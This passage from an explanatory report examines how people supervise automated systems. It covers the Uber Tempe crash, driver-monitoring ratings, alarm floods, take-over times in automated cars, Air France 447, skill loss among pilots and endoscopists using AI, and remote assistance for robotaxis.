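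- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, but the researchers gave this little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a real loss.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and rescues.

The first objection is the most serious, because an assistant that keeps working might well help people deal with a broken valve. But the result is still useful, because a plant operator who buys such a system wants help with plant faults, and the experiment gives some evidence that more help need not weaken the crew's response to them. Wickens and colleagues accept that their evidence did not come from professionals in realistic settings, and they say the question is still open for complex workplaces. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification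 of automation failures, which may help future experimenters agree on which failures to test.

Newer tests mostly involve ordinary motorists monitoring automated cars, and their findings also conflict. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, did a meta-analysis because some studies had found that drivers looked away from the road markedly more, while others had not. An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), suggests one reason. It found that situation awareness deteriorated when drivers turned to other tasks, and a more automated car gives them more opportunity to do so.

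### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system and employed a person to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's records and an inward-facing camera:

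| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back its brakes | Still looking down |
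| About 1 | Still holding back its brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |

The software lost track of where the pedestrian was going because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do so.

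Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert her at the start of that second. If it could no longer prevent a crash by braking within its limits, it slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The design therefore depended on the operator paying attention.

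The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

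#### What Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the braking system could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but a British research centre, Thatcham, repeated the scenario on a test track. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

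Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one in autumn 2017. Previously, one person watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally as part of her work, and she had nobody beside her to spot a hazard or object to her watching the television show.

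The inward-facing camera could have revealed what she was doing, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and dismissed half of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had reviewed this operator's videos. Uber had given her a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

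The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She was also deliberately breaking the rules by streaming a show, which complacency does not excuse. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and she had driven it 73 times in automated mode. Uber was relying on operators to stay alert with almost nothing to do, and it had good reason to know that some did not, because it had caught 18 of them with phones.

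When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and kept Volvo's safety systems on. It stopped delaying the brakes and limited its cars to 25 mph. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four and required a break after two. Mackworth's work gives some support for short watches, though ones shorter than two hours, since his volunteers' performance held up when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

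### Keeping drivers' eyes on the road

Millions of motorists now supervise a driving system as the Uber operator did, but without her training. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has followed drivers as they get used to level 2 systems. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study in which people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

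In a later study, 29 volunteers borrowed a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. They were much more likely to check a phone or eat while the system was on than when driving unassisted. Some became more distracted over time, but others were distracted from the beginning, so complacency that builds with experience does not fully explain the behavior.

Carmakers first tried to keep drivers attentive by detecting force on the steering wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study of 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla, whose Autopilot then relied on this method alone. If the sensor detected too little force, the car displayed a reminder, then gave stronger warnings, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot. According to Electronics360, the drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received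 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half came while the driver had a hand on the wheel.

Many of the drivers soon learned the timing of the reminders and nudged the wheel when one was due. The escalation worked in the sense that they changed their behaviour to avoid its later stages. But they had learned to trigger the sensor, which a person can do while reading a message. IIHS president David Harkey remarked that drivers will do exactly what a system trains them to treat as attention.

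A camera that follows the driver's head and eyes is harder to fool, and it measures something closer to attention. Many systems still used such cameras poorly or not at all when IIHS published its first safeguard ratings in March 2024. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), only one of 14 systems, from Lexus, was rated "acceptable", while two were "marginal" and 11 were "poor". To be rated "good", a system had to monitor both gaze and hands and use several kinds of escalating alert.

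How quickly a system alerts the driver also matters. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that one of the better systems, from Nissan, gave audible and visual alerts about six seconds after the driver disengaged and pulsed the brakes at about 21 seconds. Seven systems did not combine two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels more than a quarter of a mile. In Tempe, the operator's last look down lasted about five seconds, so even the six-second alert would not have sounded. It would have sounded during her 26.5-second look on the previous lap, and might have stopped the habit. Such a system will often act too late to save a driver from a particular hazard, so its main value may be in preventing long looks from becoming normal.

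Monitoring drivers' eyes also has limits. Ford's BlueCruise already monitored drivers with a camera, but this did not prevent the two fatal crashes. The driver in San Antonio was probably distracted by the car's navigation screen. The one in Philadelphia had been drinking, was speeding and had probably been using a phone. The NTSB found that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement", according to Collision Repair Mag. In 2026 the NTSB called for better monitoring systems and federal performance standards. A camera can track where a driver is looking, but a drunk or daydreaming driver can look straight at a stationary car and fail to react.

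Designers can also give drivers something to do. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others, including Ford's and Nissan's, stay on and share the steering. In a survey of 1,260 owners described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, those with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free in situations that would make most drivers uneasy. This fits the idea that people stay more involved when they still make some decisions and take some actions themselves. But the survey covers only what owners said they would do, and people who buy different cars may differ in other ways.

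None of these studies measured crashes. They give reasonable evidence that drivers' attention drifts and that drivers learn to cheat a weak sensor, but much less evidence about how many collisions a good camera prevents. To measure that, researchers would need to compare crash rates in similar cars with different monitoring, over far more miles than a few dozen volunteers can drive.

### When every alarm sounds at once

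In a control room, the alarm system does much of the sampling and comparing. It checks thousands of readings and alerts the operator when one crosses a limit, which spares him a task he would do badly. But one fault can push many readings over their limits. If a pump stops, the flow falls, a tank runs low, another overfills and temperatures drift. Engineers call the resulting burst of alarms an alarm flood. Each alarm may be reasonable by itself, but together they can hide the fault that caused them.

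On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed several parts of the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A valve then stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not get out. The excess eventually reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the first disturbance, a pipe there broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people.

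Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and respond. Guidance from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, later suggested that an operator can manage about 10 alarms in the first ten minutes after a serious upset. The rate at Milford Haven was about 125 per operator every ten minutes.

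Operators cope with a flood of alarms by acknowledging them without reading them, which silences the horn. This helps explain why layer-of-protection analysis counts the operator's response as only one layer of protection. Additional alarms don't each add another chance to catch the fault, and they may make the operator more likely to miss it.

The usual remedy starts with a review of every alarm. Engineers delete alarms that require no action from the operator and give high priority to only a few of the rest. They also program the system to suppress alarms that merely follow from a known event, such as low flow from a pump that has already stopped. This can cut the alarm rate sharply, but it is harder to show that it reduces accidents. Suppression is also risky, because an engineer who misjudges which alarms are redundant may suppress one that the operator needs.

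Better alarms would have helped at Milford Haven, but the investigators also criticised the displays, which showed operators individual parts of the process without a good overview. A simple comparison of how much liquid was entering the vessel and how much was leaving would have shown that it was filling up, regardless of the valve's indicator.

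## Taking back control: time and skill

When a machine reaches its limits, the person who takes over needs enough time to act and enough skill to act well. Researchers have studied the time needed most closely in cars. Suppose the driver of a level 3 car is reading a message on her phone when the car approaches roadworks, can't find the lane markings and sounds a chime. She has to realise what the chime means, look up, see that her lane is closed, and work out whether there is room to move over. She also has to set down the phone, put her hands on the wheel and her foot on the pedal, and steer.

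Some of these steps overlap. Her hands may reach the wheel before she understands anything, because grabbing it is close to a reflex.

Take-over time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first control action. Researchers often define this action as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Take-over time therefore ends when the driver begins to steer, even though the car is still in the closed lane. The time budget, which runs until it is too late to act, must also cover the rest of the manoeuvre.

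### What slows drivers down

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean of the 520 average take-over times, one for each group and condition, was 2.72 seconds. In one experiment, people who had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average, while in another, people who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds.

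To find out what causes such differences, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Change in conditions | Change in mean take-over time | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
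| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| A second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Using a handheld phone lengthens take-over time much more than watching a film on a mounted screen, probably because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Drivers with a longer time budget also take longer to take over, because they use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their position, so a long take-over time can be a sign that the driver is being careful.

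Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts the logarithm of the take-over time:

ln(take-over time) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if a condition is present and 0 if it isn't. Because the model uses logarithms, the effects multiply. Holding a device has a coefficient of 0.231, and e^0.231 is about 1.26, so it makes a take-over 26% slower. Having to consider other road users makes it 20% slower. In the most common set-up, an urgent situation with an audible request and a hands-free visual task, the model predicts 2.15 seconds. With a device in the driver's hand and other road users around, this becomes:

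2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds

In the model, holding a device delays people by about 0.6 seconds, less than half the delay found in the direct comparisons. Both methods show that holding a device slows people down, but the exact delay is too uncertain to base a car's design on.

The researchers found no consistent effect of age, even though reactions slow as people get older. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly when there is no hurry, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

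A fast take-over can still be unsafe. In some of the experiments, drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Take-over time doesn't measure this, since a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after one second still counts as fast. Requests that indicated where the hazard was didn't make people faster, but they might still help them choose the right action.

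Real drivers probably take longer to respond than the averages in these experiments. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in more than one condition, and people are about a second faster the second time. An owner's first urgent request to take over may come after months of uneventful driving. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. Only five of the experiments used real cars. People in a simulator may hurry less because they can't get hurt, or respond faster because they expect something to happen.

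Drivers have taken over faster in real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. This is weak evidence about ordinary owners, because the reports seem to come mainly from test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

### Why the average misleads

Drivers who are slow to take back control are the most likely to crash, so a designer needs to know how many people take much longer than average. Take-over times are usually skewed, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but a few people take very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has roughly this shape.

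Suppose, for illustration, that take-over times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The bell curve of their logarithms then has this variance and mean:

σ² = ln(1 + (2 ÷ 3)²) ≈ 0.368, so σ ≈ 0.606

μ = ln 3 − σ² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.915

A time budget of 7 seconds is (ln 7 − 0.915) ÷ 0.606 ≈ 1.70 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, and about 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation gives the other rows:

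| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet acted | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 38% | 108 m |
| 5 seconds | 13% | 181 m |
| 7 seconds | 4% | 253 m |
| 10 seconds | 1% | 361 m |

If 100,000 cars each make one takeover request a day, about 1,000 drivers a day will fail to act within 10 seconds. A designer who assumed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would expect only about 20. Boeing had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, where one test pilot reacted far more slowly than is typical.

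Even the lognormal curve leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep, because they are a different population from the volunteers in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues warn, for much the same reason, that their averages can't show which time budget is safe.

### Choosing a time budget

Earlier requests to take over would give drivers more time, but the car can issue one only after it has detected the problem. It can use a map to identify a motorway exit minutes ahead, but if its sensors recognise a stationary lorry at 200 metres, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach it in 5.5 seconds.

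Asking too early also carries a risk, because a driver who takes over and sees no reason for the request may treat the next one as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that experimenters recommended between 5 and 15 seconds of warning. The recommendations varied partly because the experimenters tested different situations and judged success differently. Some counted collisions, while others asked people how comfortable they felt. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

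Liang and colleagues propose that the car adapt the budget to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. By one calculation from a set of published experiments, the recommended budgets included an average buffer of 6 seconds, compared with an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. If that is right, drivers need most of the budgeted time after they first touch the controls.

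The 6-second figure is less reliable than it looks because it partly reflects which time budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, or the only one. Researchers who compare 4 seconds with 7 and recommend 7 have not shown that 7 is enough.

The car must also predict the take-over time before it makes the request. It can detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and usually where she is looking, which should help it distinguish a driver who is ready from one who is absorbed in a film. Estimating her state of mind from her heart rate is much less reliable. The prediction is likely to be worst for unusual drivers, who most need extra time. Adapting the time budget to the driver seems promising for comfort, but the car still needs a plan for a driver who does not respond.

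### When the driver does not respond

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires such a plan. It covers cars that drive themselves within a lane on motorway-type roads, including some that can also change lanes. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

The regulation calls the request to take over a "transition demand". The car issues this demand for planned events, such as its motorway exit, and unplanned ones, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen from a lorry. It also shuts off any film or other distraction on its built-in screens and keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond.

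If the driver hasn't taken over after at least ten seconds, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It stops in its lane, or possibly on the shoulder if it is equipped to change lanes. After a severe fault, the manoeuvre can begin immediately.

The car handles sudden dangers without the driver. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. It then performs an emergency manoeuvre. Braking at that rate from 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, takes:

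36.1² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 130 metres

A car that detects a stationary lorry at 200 metres has room to stop by itself, but not enough to give its driver ten seconds' notice. Because the car can stop without her, the driver's role is far less demanding than that of a level 2 driver. Her response mostly determines whether the car continues its journey or stops on the motorway. Stopping there is dangerous, but usually better than hitting the lorry. She can still override the car at any time, so if she is startled, she may steer into danger that the car would have avoided.

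### Nuclear plants and the first half hour

Nuclear engineers give people much more time. When they check whether a reactor design can survive an accident, they assume that operators do nothing useful for a fixed period after the accident begins. Germany and several other European countries have set this period at 30 minutes. The designers of the EPR, a large European reactor, assumed no action from the control room for 30 minutes and none elsewhere in the plant for an hour. An American standard varies the delay with the type of event and action.

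Nuclear operators need more time than drivers to take back control, even though pressing a button is as quick as turning a wheel. They have to work out what has happened from hundreds of readings, find the right procedure and check their conclusion with colleagues. The plant therefore needs pumps, valves and water supplies that can cool the reactor automatically in the meantime. This equipment is expensive, but designers can give operators that time because a shut-down reactor stays in one place, while a car that can't detect the road can't keep driving for half an hour.

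The rule doesn't protect the plant from operators who act early and make things worse. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Less than three minutes later, operators shut one pump off and throttled the other because a misleading reading led them to think the cooling system was too full. Water was actually escaping through a valve that had stuck open, and part of the core melted. Analysts who ignore helpful actions for 30 minutes should also consider which harmful ones the crew might take, and whether the controls should block or delay them.

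### Air France flight 447

Pilots often have less time than nuclear operators but more than drivers. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots on the flight deck. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings. About a second later, one co-pilot announced that he had the controls.

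The aircraft was flying level, and would have continued safely if the pilots had held its angle and engine power roughly steady. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning the air no longer flowed over the wings smoothly enough to hold it up. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute of the initial failure, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

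France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Thin air makes an aircraft respond differently, so experience from take-off and landing does not fully carry over. The two men may never have acquired this skill, rather than lost it, as Bainbridge had feared would happen to the generation after the manual operators.

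The aircraft also made the problem harder to understand. When the autopilot disconnected, the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds but stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

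Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and flown on safely, so lack of practice does not fully explain the crash. But the accident does show that a pilot can take over quickly, and so do very well by the usual measure, without then flying the aircraft safely.

### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues tested how automation affects pilots' skills by having sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed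 instrument.

Pilots who said their minds wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This fits the idea that people keep their mental skills partly by following what the machine does. It doesn't prove that mind-wandering erodes skill, because less capable pilots might be more easily distracted.

Research outside aviation has had similar results. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that, without practice, people's performance declined less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones. Bainbridge worried more about the loss of physical skill than this evidence justifies, at least for people who had learned the skill thoroughly.

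Manual skills can still fade if practice is rare enough. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, were less precise than short-haul pilots. The difference in recent practice is the most plausible explanation, although the two groups also flew different aircraft.

#### Doctors who got used to AI

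The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills is a medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those they still did without it in the three months after.

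| Examinations | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused this, doctors who had each done thousands of examinations missed adenomas they would previously have found in about 6 of every 100 patients.

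The study did not include a comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. For example, the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors with a heavier workload may search less thoroughly.

The last row also makes the result harder to interpret. In randomised trials, doctors have generally found more adenomas with this kind of software, but the doctors using it here found fewer than they had found alone a few months before. The patients or the workload may have changed, or the doctors' own searching may have deteriorated so much that the software only partly made up for it.

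Even if AI was responsible, three months may have changed the doctors' habits rather than their ability. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's coloured box may search less actively without it and recover after a reminder, whereas one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining. The study can't show which of these happened. It is a reason for hospitals to monitor detection rates without AI after introducing it, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

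### Keeping people able to take over

Simulator practice is the best supported of the usual remedies, provided it includes surprises. Casner, Geven and Kent Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall in a simulator. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when the emergencies came as they had in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied a great deal when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. This suggests that they had learned what to expect in the test as well as how to handle the emergencies.

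Trainers can respond by varying the exercises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues compared ten pilots trained with unpredictable, varied problems with ten trained with predictable ones. The pilots trained with unpredictable problems did better in a later surprise test. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in a simulator to handle full stalls and unreliable airspeed, the two problems that the crew of flight 447 faced. It is hard to measure how many crashes this prevents, because such crashes are so rare.

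Drivers get almost none of this training. The experiments suggest that even one practice take-over makes the next about a second faster, which is more than most changes to the warning would achieve. But the second take-over usually came soon after the first, so the benefit may not last until a real request months later.

Another remedy is to have people regularly do the work by hand. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested this with the same kind of engine-gauge simulation as in the 1993 experiment. Participants who monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session later caught more of the automatic system's failures than those who did not. This is good evidence that manual work restores attention for a while, but weaker evidence that it preserves skill over years. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable.

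Manual practice on real work can cost more than it saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients with AI and 25% without it. If a hospital switches the software off one day in five to keep them in practice, it misses adenomas in:

0.2 × 5 = 1 extra patient in every 100

Suppose also that the software breaks down on 2% of days, and that without practice the doctors would find adenomas in 6 fewer patients per 100 on those days. Even if the practice prevents this loss completely, it saves only:

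0.02 × 6 = 0.12 patients in every 100

The hospital would do better to let the doctors practise on recorded examinations. The trade-off is different if doctors need the skill every day to catch the software's mistakes, if practice has almost no downside (as when a pilot hand-flies an approach in clear weather), or if one failure could kill hundreds of people.

#### Handing tasks back and forth

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does as the work goes on. It might take over a task when the operator is overloaded and hand it back when the workload drops. The trigger can be an event such as an alarm, a sign of the operator's state such as heart rate, or a drop in performance.

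Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. With adaptive automation, performance improved by about 0.35 standard deviations and workload fell by about 0.50. Safety-related measures, such as awareness and responses to failures, improved by about 0.30, which means that the average person with adaptive automation did better on them than roughly 62% of people without it.

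These are useful gains, but none of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over a long period. Only two tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline, apparently because the machine had handled the critical parts. This weakness is predictable, because a system that helps whenever the work gets difficult gives people little practice at the difficult parts, which they would have to do in an emergency. To preserve skill, the system would sometimes have to return a hard task when the person has time to do it and a mistake would do little harm.

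The trigger also affects how well the system works. Johnson found the largest benefits when the system responded to the person's state, and the smallest and least consistent when it responded to poor performance. Operators may feel they could have recovered from a small error themselves, and may resent a machine that steps in. These comparisons are tentative because the studies covered very different tasks.

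Every switch is also a small take-over, with the same delays and misunderstandings. If the machine returns a task without making this clear, the operator may think the machine is still doing it, leaving it undone. The display should therefore show who has each task. If a task can't safely go undone even for a few seconds, the machine should keep doing it until the operator confirms the take-over.

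## Helping from a distance

A driver or pilot who takes back control is inside the vehicle. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so when it meets something it can't interpret, the person who helps may be on another continent. If that person is a remote driver, safety depends on their reactions and on the connection, whereas a remote assistant only advises the car, which stays in control.

Most public information about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026 he wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States, and all replied. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compared its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. The remote staff can give a lorry information but cannot steer it.

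### From the car's question to its next move

Motional's letter describes a typical request. A robotaxi arrives to collect a passenger and finds unusual traffic controls. It stops and contacts the company's centre in Las Vegas, sending information about the scene and a proposed plan. A remote worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and goes ahead only if it detects no danger. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send someone to it.

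Waymo assigns each request to any free assistant with the right certification, who then returns to a shared pool. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way round an obstacle. The cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and they keep working on the problem while they wait. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

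This arrangement avoids the worst problem of monitoring, because nobody has to stare at an uneventful road for hours. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help. An assistant can't correct a mistake like Waymo's school-bus fault of autumn 2025 unless something prompts the car to request help.

Remote staff are also useful after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. An assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. Koopman wanted the same after the Cruise crash, with a person looking at the scene before the car moves. Waymo doesn't guarantee this, however. It says in its letter that it designed its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed what happened.

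### What the companies disclosed

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* combines the letters with answers to later questions. The delays in this table are for a signal travelling one way, in milliseconds (ms):

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | Where staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms |
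| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the exception in allowing remote driving. It wrote in its letter that staff may take direct control only after every other option has failed. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when they take over, and its software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that staff can move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for a crew to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specialist can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said nobody had used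 this tool outside training.

Waymo reported having about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. Some press reports described this as the total number Waymo employs, but the total must be much higher. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, so 70 positions need roughly 300 people.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Markey's office called this an unprecedented safety risk. Waymo replied that it trains these assistants in local road rules and keeps the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the United States. Neither side offered error rates for the two groups, which would best settle the matter.

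Every company refused to disclose how often its vehicles get help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said that the raw number of requests reveals little, since the car resolves most of them itself. That objection is fair, because the raw number would count a question about litter on the back seat the same as one about a blocked road. But Markey had also asked how often a person's input changes what the car does, and Waymo withheld that too. Motional reported one trend, that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but the change in share doesn't show whether the total number of interactions went up or down.

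Senator Edward J. Markey published his findings on 31 March and urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office also announced that he would introduce legislation on where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report.

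### Delay and the view through a camera

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the person. A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the car receives each command a moment after the driver gives it. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the car travels for half a second between an event and the earliest possible response to it, even if the driver reacts instantly:

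| Speed | Distance covered in half a second |
|---|---|
| 30 mph | 6.7 m |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m |
| 2 mph | 0.4 m |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This is a good reason to allow remote driving only at very low speeds, as Tesla does. The office acknowledges that nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance.

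Latency matters much less in remote assistance, because the car handles sudden dangers itself. An assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply, so an extra tenth of a second on the network makes little difference. The scene can still change during those seconds if, for example, a school bus extends its stop arm just after the assistant has looked at it. A legal limit on network delay wouldn't prevent that, but the car can reduce the risk by checking the scene again before it acts.

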